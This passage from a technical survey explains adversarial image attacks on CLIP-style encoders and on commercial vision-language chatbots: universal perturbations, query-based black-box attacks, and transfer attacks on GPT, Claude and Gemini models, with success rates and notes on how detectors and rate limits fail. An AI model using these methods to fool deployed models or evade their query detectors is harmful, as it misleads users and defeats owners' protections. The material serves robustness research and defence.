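| SIA, which transforms the image at random | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

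The weak transfer at 40 dB is therefore partly due to the use of PGD and small changes. The team did not run SIA against the fully tuned encoders, so 92.4% is a poor guide to how safe they are. However, the team concedes that resizing or flipping an image can undo their attack, and many services resize every upload.

Video models provide a second test of fine-tuning. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked four systems that find when an action, such as a frisbee catch, starts and ends in a long video. All four build on VideoMAE, a public video encoder. Three keep it frozen, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it through small added modules. The attack, TVA, moves each frame's features away from their original values and makes neighbouring frames less alike, since video models rely on smooth changes.

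With perturbations of up to 8/255 and four steps, TVA lowered the average precision of the three frozen systems from about 50% to below 0.5%. AdaTAD fell from 53.2% to 4.1%. An ordinary momentum attack on the same encoder left AdaTAD at 19.2% and the frozen systems at about 7%. Fine-tuning through small modules helped AdaTAD a little against the momentum attack and very little against TVA, much as low-rank tuning did for images.

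### One perturbation for every image

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image or video. A universal perturbation δ has to work on images that the attacker has never seen:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\cos\left(f(x+\delta),\ f(x)\right)\right]$$

D is a collection of images that the attacker happens to have, and 𝔼 means the average over it. At each step, the attacker adds the same δ to a batch of images, averages the gradients and updates δ. The attacker thus trains δ on the collection much as a developer trains a network's weights. Afterwards, attacking a new image only requires adding δ to it.

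Universal attacks are weaker than attacks tailored to each image. In results that Silva and colleagues list for finding captions with a CLIP encoder, a universal attack on the images alone succeeded 95.5% of the time with a budget of 12/255, while their own tailored attack reached 99.8% with 2/255.

Early universal attacks targeted classifiers, and many needed class labels, which an encoder on its own lacks. Several groups have since developed attacks that work without labels, and some of these don't need suitable images either.

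*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) introduces GD-UAP, a method that needs no images and works the same way whatever the network's task. It feeds the perturbation to the network by itself and makes the responses at every layer as large as possible. When the perturbation is added to a real image, these spurious responses overwhelm the responses to the image.

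Ban and Dong's pretrained adversarial perturbations are universal perturbations meant to work on a model after its owner fine-tunes it. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) describes them as raising the activations of the encoder's early layers. Those layers respond to simple features such as edges and textures, and fine-tuning tends to change them least, so a perturbation aimed at them is more likely to survive. AdvEncoder, the attack in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, instead alters an image's fine detail and needs neither the pretraining data nor knowledge of the task. *Downstream Transfer Attack* keeps Ban and Dong's setting but makes a separate perturbation for each image.

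### X-Transfer

These methods mostly use one surrogate or a few. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) asked whether one perturbation could fool many CLIP models on many datasets if the attacker drew on up to 64 surrogates. To save computation, X-Transfer averages the loss in the formula above over only a few of these surrogates at each step.

It chooses them with a rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines and has to learn which pay best while playing. Each surrogate i gets a score:

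$$\mathrm{UCB}_i = R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Rᵢ is a running average of the surrogate's recent losses. The loss is a cosine similarity, so a high value means that the perturbation is not yet fooling this surrogate. nᵢ counts how often the attack has used the surrogate, and n is the total number of selections. The second term is larger for surrogates that the attack has used less often. Suppose that after 100 selections the attack has used one encoder 50 times, with R = 0.3, and another 5 times, with R = 0.1. Their scores are about 0.73 and 1.46, so the attack picks the second next, although it looks easier to fool. At each step the attack takes the encoders with the highest scores, averages their gradients and updates δ.

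The team trained each perturbation on one pass through ImageNet with a budget of 12/255, 1.5 times the common 8/255. They tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, five from OpenAI and four from other developers. Success on each of eight classification datasets is the share of its original accuracy that the encoder loses, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a success of 75%. The table gives averages over the nine targets, in percent.

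| Surrogates in the pool (used per step) | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet | Car models | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 31.2 | 26.3 | 48.4 |
| 16 (4) | 97.5 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 52.1 | 69.2 |
| 32 (8) | 97.6 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 60.0 | 73.6 |
| 64 (16) | 97.8 | 89.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 75.6 |

X-Transfer's advantage comes from its pool of surrogates. With a single surrogate, it is unremarkable compared with earlier attacks. C-PGC, the best earlier attack designed for CLIP, reached 51.6%, and Meta-UAP, computed on three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, reached 50.8%. Even GD-UAP reached 40.7% without using any images or a CLIP model.

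The overall average understates that difference, because nearly any universal perturbation succeeds on the datasets of tiny images. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 99.2% of the altered CIFAR-100 images as rays, and 87.6% of those from CIFAR-10 as ships. A model that labels every image a ship is still right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the attack's success rate there can hardly exceed 90%. The wrong answers on ImageNet were much more varied, and the most common, "jay", made up 18.0%. Across the four datasets where a single surrogate did worst (ImageNet, car models, scenes and STL-10), average success rose from 26% with one surrogate to 63% with 64.

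In Huang and colleagues' comparison using the pool of 16, choosing surrogates at random gave 66.9% and the bandit rule gave 69.2%. Random choice therefore accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement over a single surrogate. This doesn't support their claim that the reward, meaning the preference for surrogates that are hard to fool, is the main driver of success. Yang and colleagues likewise found that random selection from a larger set of classifiers accounted for most of the improvement.

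Using one surrogate per step from the pool of 16 worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days instead of 8 on a graphics processor. An attacker doesn't need a particular set of images either. Replacing ImageNet with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, lowered the success rate only from 69.2% to 65.4%.

"Unseen" also needs some qualification, because the pool of 64 surrogates contains close relatives of all four non-OpenAI targets. For example, one target is a large encoder that Meta trained on its MetaCLIP data, and the pool includes seven smaller encoders trained on MetaCLIP data. The five OpenAI targets are a stricter test, because OpenAI never released their training data and no surrogate learned from it.

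To a person, many of the perturbations resemble buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text, and they become clearer as the pool grows. CLIP often classifies them as something else, and on a dataset of scenes it labelled 30.7% of the altered pictures "cheese factory". Surrogates fine-tuned on satellite pictures produced perturbations that looked like satellite pictures. Changing the attacker's own images made no such difference, which suggests that the pattern comes from what the surrogates learned.

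Huang and colleagues also made a targeted version, which pulls every image towards one sentence chosen by the attacker. To test it, they added the sentence to the list of classes and counted how often the encoder picked it. With 64 surrogates, the encoder picked the target sentence 80.4% of the time, averaged over ten sentences, and 57.2% of the time on ImageNet. Adversarially trained encoders are far better at resisting perturbations with a pixel budget, as a later section describes.

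### Weaker results on models that describe images

The team then added the same perturbations to images given to four models that combine a CLIP encoder with a language model. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each model lost with the pool of 64. COCO and Flickr30K test captioning, and OK-VQA and VizWiz test question answering.

| Model | Image encoder | COCO | Flickr30K | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
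|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |

The average is 38%, about half the figure for classification. Adding more surrogates no longer helps reliably. On VizWiz, the pool of 64 did less damage to all four models than the pool of 32, and GD-UAP did better against MiniGPT-4, at 6.5%.

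MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 have the same encoder, yet BLIP-2 lost about three times as much on average. The components on top of the encoder clearly matter here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that many systems simply share one weakness. Image size may be part of the reason. The team stretched the 224 by 224 pixel perturbation to 448 for MiniGPT-4 and 364 for BLIP-2, but didn't test the effect of size separately.

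Attacks tailored to each image still do better, though by a smaller margin than on CLIP itself. By the same measure, Patch Representation Misalignment reduced LLaVA's caption score by 47% and its accuracy on OK-VQA by 31%, using one surrogate and a budget of 8/255. X-Transfer reduced them by 30% and 32%, using 64 surrogates and a budget of 12/255. On OpenFlamingo, the tailored attack reduced the caption score by 48% and question accuracy by 35%, compared with 53% and 28% for X-Transfer. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, so only large differences are informative.

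Lu and colleagues compared the approaches on questions about videos. X-Transfer changed 32.2% of the correct answers of a newer LLaVA model to wrong ones, and an ordinary momentum attack on SigLIP, which that model uses as its encoder, changed 59.1%. The momentum attack had two advantages, the right encoder and a new perturbation for each video, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

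An attacker might accept the weaker result because it is convenient. Huang and colleagues have published their perturbations in a collection called X-TransferBench, and applying one takes about three lines of code. Using them requires no knowledge of gradients and no access to a surrogate model. Critics consider the effort that such attacks require unrealistic, and the published perturbations reduce that effort.

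### A generator in place of a fixed perturbation

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from May 2026, argues that a single shared perturbation often fails because images vary too much, and proposes training a generator network once to produce a different perturbation for each image. The attacker picks a "threat image", such as a photograph of a ship, and trains the generator so that the features of every altered picture match those of the ship. The head should then give every altered picture the same output as the ship, whatever its task. Each new image needs only one pass through the generator, so the method keeps most of the convenience of a universal perturbation.

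The test covered ten encoders, and an attack succeeded if a head gave the altered image the same label as the threat image. When the attacker trained the generator on CIFAR-10 and the head also classified CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was nearly 100%. When the head classified animal photographs instead, the rate averaged 60.8% and ranged from 21.2% to 98.3% depending on the encoder. Training the generator on the larger photographs of STL-10 raised the average on animals to 88.6%. The attack doesn't use information about the task, but it works better when the attacker's training images resemble the ones the system will receive.

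The encoders were all small ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker had their exact weights. X-Transfer's attacker doesn't have its targets' weights, and those targets are harder to attack, so the 2026 results don't show whether a generator would beat a fixed perturbation against CLIP.

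## Using the target model's answers

An attacker who has no good surrogate can still send images to the target model and learn from its outputs. This requires no knowledge of the encoder, but it can take thousands or even millions of queries per image, depending mostly on how much information each output contains.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

PGD needs the gradient of the loss. If the target returns a score for every class, the attacker can work out the loss L for any image and measure its slope by trial. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the slope for pixel value i as:

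$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here eᵢ stands for a change to pixel value i alone, and h is a very small step. The attacker raises the value slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two losses. This method, called a finite difference, takes two queries per pixel value. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a single gradient takes 301,056 queries and a ten-step PGD attack takes about three million.

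ZOO estimates the gradient for only 128 values at a time and updates those values immediately. It can also search for a perturbation of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge it to fit the image, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) instead change every value at once, using random noise patterns u:

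$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

The attacker measures the loss with each noise pattern added to the image and again with it subtracted, then weights the pattern by the difference. σ sets the strength of the noise. The team used about 50 queries per estimate. Each estimate is rough because a few dozen patterns cover very little of a 150,528-dimensional space. But the errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel, while the true slope keeps moving the image in the same direction.

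### Random search

The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding one-pixel-wide vertical stripes to the image, each at the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to either the highest or the lowest value the budget allows. The attacker keeps the change only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the runner-up. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels, and later ones are smaller.

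The team tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of about 13/255, counting any wrong label as a success. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries against Inception-v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against VGG-16, and the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the stripes alone were often enough. The square shape also matters, because the average for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401 queries when the team changed scattered pixels independently instead. The attack's design exploits how convolutional networks like these three process images, so the counts may not hold for the transformers used in most pretrained models.

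Random search can also expose defences that only appear to work. Some models resist PGD because their gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. One adversarially trained digit classifier kept 36.0% accuracy against PGD with full access and 100 restarts, but 2.4% against the Square Attack, which used only the model's scores. Both attacks were limited in the total size of the change rather than in the change to each pixel.

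### When the target returns less

Ilyas and colleagues ran the same kind of targeted attack on Inception-v3 using three kinds of reply from the model, with a perturbation budget of about 13/255. The last column shows the cost at the price they quote for Clarifai, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, ignoring the free allowance.

| Reply | Success (%) | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2 | 11,550 | $28 |
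| Top label and its score | 93.6 | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90 | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |

When the target returns only the top few scores, the attacker's chosen class is usually missing from the reply, so the attacker has no score to raise. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of the chosen class. The attack alternates between moving this image as close to the original as it can while keeping the class in the reply, and raising the class's score. With a larger budget, it made Google's Cloud Vision service label a picture of skiers "dog".

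When the model returns only a label, the attack replaces the missing score with how often slightly noisy copies of the image still get the chosen label. Each score takes 50 queries, so a single gradient estimate takes about 2,500 queries.

### Walking back along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) proposed a different approach to targets that return only a label. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image that the target already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and gradually moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. The attack wastes many queries on random moves that fail. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses information from the failed moves.

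1. Blend the wrongly labelled image with the original, and use a binary search to find the point where the label changes.
2. Send about 100 slightly altered copies of the image at that point. Average the alterations, counting those that keep the wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. The average points away from the region of the correct label.
3. Move the image in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and start again.

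The second step works only near the boundary. Anywhere else, all the copies would get the same label and the attacker would learn nothing.

The table shows the largest change to any pixel value, on the scale from 0 to 255, for the median of 100 ImageNet photographs. The target is a ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 67 | 60 | 8 |
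| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

HopSkipJump gets within the common perturbation budget of 16/255 in about 1,000 queries when any wrong label counts as success, but it is still outside that budget after 20,000 queries when the attacker chooses the label.

Targeted label-only attacks remain difficult. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, argue that a major obstacle is finding a direction that leads to the chosen class at all. Their attack moves every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose whether each one goes up or down. They based these choices on the sign of the difference between the original photograph and another one. On ImageNet, the resulting direction reached the chosen class 10.1% of the time if the other photograph belonged to that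 class, and 0.5% if it did not. GuidedRay therefore makes many varied directions from photographs of the chosen class and tests each with one query. It beat five other attacks at every query limit tested, from 500 to 5,000.

### Combining surrogates with queries

Surrogates can supply a much better starting point, as they did when Suya and colleagues ran the Square Attack after a transfer attempt. They can also do this when the target returns only a label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) starts a targeted attack of this kind from a perturbation made on CLIP. Against a ResNet-50, with a budget of 16/255, this reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. The CLIP perturbation was nearly enough for half of the images, which succeeded within 12 queries, but the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

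Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, use the replies to adjust the surrogates' influence and never search over pixels directly. Their method, BASES, minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

$$x^{*}(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i\, L_i(x', y^{*})$$

Here x′ must stay within the budget, y* is the chosen label, and the 20 weights w start equal. The attacker computes x* with PGD and sends it to the target. If the attack fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, makes one image with its weight raised and another with its weight lowered, and sends both. The attacker keeps the weights whose image did better and moves on to the next surrogate. The attacker therefore adjusts 20 numbers instead of 150,528.

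The table compares BASES with GFCS, an earlier hybrid that searches along surrogates' gradients. The perturbation budget is 16/255, and each cell gives the average number of queries and the targeted success rate.

| Target | Related models among the surrogates | GFCS | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | VGG-13, VGG-16 | 101 (89.1%) | 3.0 (95.9%) |
| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201 | 76 (95.2%) | 1.8 (99.4%) |
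| ResNeXt-50 | ResNeXt-101 | 86 (92.9%) | 1.8 (99.7%) |

These results depend on having good surrogates. Every target has a closely related model in the pool, and all the models were trained on ImageNet. On VGG-19, 54% of the attacks succeeded on the first query, before any adjustment, so these were ordinary transfer attacks. Adjusting the weights with the target's exact gradient, which Cai and colleagues also tested, worked about as well as using queries. The surrogates therefore seem to limit the attack more than the lack of access does.

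A label-only test supports this. The team ran the search on VGG-19 as a stand-in, saved the images, and tried them in order on six other models. The images fooled five of them almost every time. Success on the sixth, a large vision transformer, rose from 18% to only 63%, and the pool contained just one transformer. An attack on a pretrained encoder would probably need a different pool.

Against Google Cloud Vision, BASES changed the top label for 91% of images with an average of 2.9 queries. Changing the top label is easier than it sounds because the service's labels overlap. For the altered image of skiers, the service returned both "dog" and "dog like mammal", and a switch between such labels would count as a success. BASES also replaces queries with computation. It takes about 18 seconds on a graphics card to prepare each query with 20 surrogates.

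### Targets that return features or text

Some services return an image's features instead of class scores. The attacker can then score queries by the cosine similarity that Away From Start lowers. Raw features may also reveal which encoder the service uses. An attacker can run public encoders on the same image, and if one produces the same features, the attacker can download its weights and stop querying.

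Text replies are harder to learn from. A small change to the image often leaves the reply the same, so finite differences are zero. The attacker can ask a yes-or-no question, which turns the model into a label-only classifier, or use a text encoder to measure how close the reply is to a desired sentence. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, which adds noise to both methods.

Research on black-box attacks against pretrained models that combine images and text is at an early stage. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) counts only a handful of methods and criticises some for using too many queries. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) attacked three open chatbots without using their gradients. Preparing an adversarial image took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4. With a perturbation budget of 64/255,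 four times the usual maximum, the attack beat a white-box attack in some tests, but it did worse at smaller budgets.

Recent label-only attacks avoid the problem of text by using CLIP as a classifier. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks in tests that included a CLIP-based model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on CLIP in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). They choose the starting direction from the image's frequencies, which takes no queries.

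### Cost, rate limits, detection and noise

A service's owner can make query-based attacks more expensive by hiding the scores. At Clarifai's price, this raises the cost of the 2018 attack from $28 to $6,480 per image. Better label-only attacks have since narrowed this gap, but a targeted attack still usually needs far more queries with labels alone than with scores.

Rate limits are a weaker defense than one might expect. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 11,550 queries take under seven minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. A cap on each user's total queries would be a stronger obstacle if attackers could not easily open more accounts. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) puts practical limits at a few hundred to a few thousand queries. A cap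 in that range would stop most of the early attacks but not the Square Attack or BASES.

Query attacks usually send long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do, so a model's owner can look for attacks by comparing each new image with earlier ones. Such checks are not reliable protection. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that Blacklight, a detector of this kind, caught none of their attacks, although this result covers only one attack method and one detector. A more basic limit is that a detector needs several related queries to find a pattern, and BASES often succeeds with one or two.

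Owners can also add random noise to the replies, which affects finite differences most. ZOO uses a step h of 0.0001, so dividing by 2h multiplies any error in the difference between the losses by 5,000. Rounding the scores has a similar effect. Noise also disrupts HopSkipJump, because one wrong answer can send the binary search in the wrong direction. But attackers can take larger steps or average repeated replies, and averaging 100 independent replies cuts the noise to a tenth. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers whose answers are random. Noise therefore increases the number of queries an attack needs but does not rule the attack out. Noise strong enough to change labels also gives ordinary users more wrong answers.

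## Tests on closed commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that read images and answer in text, but they keep the weights, the image encoder and the training data secret. An attacker can still often make these models describe something that is not in the picture by altering the image using only public CLIP encoders. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (March 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that their method, M-Attack, did this to GPT-4o with 95 of 100 images.

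### How researchers score an attack

Almost every test has the same design. The researchers pair a source image with a target image, for example a street scene with a photograph of a child eating cake. They alter the source, usually by up to 16/255 per pixel value, so that public encoders give it features close to the target's. The commercial model then writes short descriptions of the altered image and the target image. A language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold. M-Attack's main test used 100 pairs, while most of the 2026 tests use 1,000.

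Reported success rates depend heavily on the score an attack must reach to count as a success. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes the scale given to its judge. A score of 0.3 to 0.5 means that the descriptions share a general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 means they share a subject but differ in perspective or detail. Li and colleagues counted anything above 0.3 as a success, whereas Wang and colleagues required more than 0.5.

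As a second measure, Li and colleagues assigned several keywords to each target image and counted how many the descriptions matched. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the altered images, but all of them for only 13%. In a typical success, therefore, the model describes the target's subject but not the whole scene.

People can sometimes see the changes made under a budget of 16/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to sort altered images from originals. At 16/255, they spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the originals. At 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%.

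### From whole images to crops, patches and frequencies

Most of these attacks build on one objective:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \cos\left(f(c(x+\delta)),\ f(c'(x_{\mathrm{tar}}))\right)$$

Here f is a surrogate encoder, x is the source image and x_tar is the target image, while c and c′ crop the two images and enlarge the crops to full size. The attacker averages the similarity over several surrogates. AttackVLM, an older attack that matches whole images rather than crops, succeeded on at most 2% of images against GPT-4o.

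M-Attack draws new random crops at every step, so each part of the altered image has to resemble the target by itself. Li and colleagues found that matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. This is the same overfitting to the surrogates that random resizing reduces in attacks on classifiers. Most of the improvement from cropping came from cropping the source image rather than the target.

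Zhao and colleagues, who share several members with the first team, noticed that gradients from successive crops were almost at right angles, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The surrogates are vision transformers, so a shift of a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Their second version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step. They show that the variance of this average is at most:

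$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar{\rho}\right)$$

σ² is the variance with one crop, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the crops' errors. If ρ̄ were 0.1, ten crops would cut the variance to 19% of its original value and a hundred crops to about 11%, so the first few crops bring most of the benefit. M-Attack-V2 also replaces heavy cropping of the target with a few photographs that resemble it.

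Other methods match finer features. FOA-Attack (2025) groups patch features into clusters and matches those, and MPCAttack (2026) adds other kinds of surrogate, including DINOv2. PRAF-Attack, by Wang and colleagues, starts from a coarse, blocky copy of the target and sharpens it in stages. It also matches features from the surrogates' middle layers. In a test on 100 pairs, leaving out those layers cut success on GPT-5.4 from 69% to 36%. Hu and colleagues had likewise found that attacking all of CLIP's layers worked better than attacking only the last.

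*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRA-Attack, which splits both patch features and pixel gradients into frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual change across an image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. The attack matches the high-frequency part of the patch features, which captures how patches differ from one another. In the pixel gradient, it weakens high frequencies by multiplying each component by (1 − d)ᵖ, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. With p = 2, a component halfway up the scale keeps a quarter of its strength. This is meant to remove fine detail that only the surrogates respond to, much as Dong and colleagues did by blurring the gradient.

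Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extend FOA-Attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their method, IAU-FOA, gives less weight to clusters without a good match and varies the image's brightness and colour during the attack. In tests on 100 pairs and six commercial models, removing the brightness and colour changes lowered average success from 85.5% to 67.5%.

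All of these attacks need several surrogate models. FRA-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 44.5% of images when it used three CLIP models as surrogates, but on only 6% when it used one. The scaling study by Liu and colleagues also found that using more CLIP encoders raised success against commercial chatbots.

### Published results

The table gives success rates in percent from the paper that introduced each attack, all at 16/255. M-Attack-V2 first appeared in February 2026, and its figures come from a later revision that covers GPT-6 models.

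| Attack and source | Date | Pairs | Threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, Li and colleagues | March 2025 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-4o 95, GPT-4.5 95 | Claude 3.5 29, Claude 3.7 37 | Gemini 2.0 78 |
| M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues | February 2026, revised later | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra 60, GPT-6.1 Sol 61, GPT-6 Luna 76 | Sonnet 5.5 97 | Gemini 3.8 Flash 95 |
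| PRAF-Attack, Wang and colleagues | May 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-4o 92.5, GPT-5.4 60.8 | Claude 4.6 69.2, Claude 4.7 76.5 | Gemini 2.5 81.3, Gemini 3.1 70.2 |
| FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues | May 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.2 46.9, GPT-5.4 44.5 | Opus 4.6 76.8, Sonnet 4.6 72.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4, Gemini 3 Flash 50.8 |
| IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues | October 2026 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna 55.7, Sol 61.4, Terra 59.6 | Opus 5 75.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash 81.2 |

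IAU-FOA averages 66.7% over its five models. MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack in that comparison, averages 45.2%, which is 21.5 points lower.

### The same attack on later models

The table above can't show whether models have become harder to fool, because the attacks, models and scoring differ between rows. A fairer test is to run the same attack on several generations of models under the same rules. This is possible because Wang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both re-ran older attacks on 1,000 pairs with a threshold of 0.5. The figure for GPT-5.6 is the average of its three versions.

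| Models, older to newer | Tested by | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | Wang and colleagues | 68.1, 23.0 | 83.9, 36.9 | 87.9, 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 | Jia and colleagues | 21.9, 28.5, not tested | 38.3, 45.4, 28.8 | 39.0, 45.3, 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.1 | Wang and colleagues | 44.2, 27.9 | 63.0, 43.8 | 72.9, 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash | Jia and colleagues | 31.2, 30.9, not tested | 50.6, 52.5, 55.3 | 67.5, 67.3, 71.3 |
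| Claude 4.6, Claude 4.7 | Wang and colleagues | 44.2, 52.7 | 64.5, 70.2 | 67.1, 72.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Jia and colleagues | 42.5, 53.5, not tested | 63.0, 72.3, 66.9 | 62.1, 72.4, 68.3 |

Whether newer models are harder to fool depends on the company. OpenAI's models became much harder to fool between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, slightly easier with GPT-5.5 and harder again with GPT-5.6. The large drop in attack success seems to have come after GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack succeeded on 98% of 100 pairs against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, while Yuan and colleagues, using a stricter test, report success on only 24.0% of 1,000 pairs against GPT-5.2. Google's models became harder to fool between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1, but the later Flash models lost a little of that improvement.

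Anthropic's models, by contrast, mostly became easier to attack. M-Attack succeeded on 29% of images against Claude 3.5 with the lenient threshold, and on 44.2% against Claude 4.6 with the strict one. Success rose again with Claude 4.7 and Opus 4.8, then dipped with Opus 5. Part of the rise from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may reflect the change of product line, since Yuan and colleagues measured 42.1% on Sonnet 4.6 and 49.2% on Opus 4.6. But the rise from 4.6 to 4.7 appears in all five attacks that worked at all well.

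Newer attacks have recovered most of the earlier losses on OpenAI's models. IAU-FOA reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4, nearly the same as M-Attack's result on GPT-4o. But its average fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 58.9% on GPT-5.6.

### Other explanations for the changes

Published attacks have an advantage on the models they were developed on. Zhao and colleagues chose their surrogates by trying combinations on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Against Claude 3.7, one pair of CLIP models succeeded on 70% of images and another pair on 6%. Against GPT-4o, the second pair did better, succeeding on 94% of images compared with 79% for the first. A fixed attack may therefore do worse on a new model simply because the new encoder is less like the surrogates, and an attacker could respond by changing them.

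Jia and colleagues likewise tuned IAU-FOA on the six commercial models in their main comparison. But they did not tune it on the five newer models, where its lead over MPCAttack was larger (21.5 points, against 16.1 on the original six). Tuning to particular models is therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

Image processing is another possible cause. The researchers compute their changes on images of 224 by 224 pixels, and each service then resizes or compresses the upload in ways it doesn't disclose. In a test by Jia and colleagues on six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered M-Attack-V2's average success from 63.8% to 55.7%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbours, lowered it to 34.3%. A company could therefore produce a fall as large as most of those in the table by changing how it prepares images, without making its encoder more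 robust.

The choice of threshold does not explain the trends within one study. When Wang and colleagues raised it to 0.8, M-Attack's success still fell from 22.4% on GPT-4o to 2.1% on GPT-5.4 and rose from 9.3% on Claude 4.6 to 13.2% on Claude 4.7. Between studies, differences in scoring and set-up can outweigh all other factors. AnyAttack, an earlier method, scored 42% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test but 0.9% in Wang and colleagues' test, which used a stricter threshold and more images.

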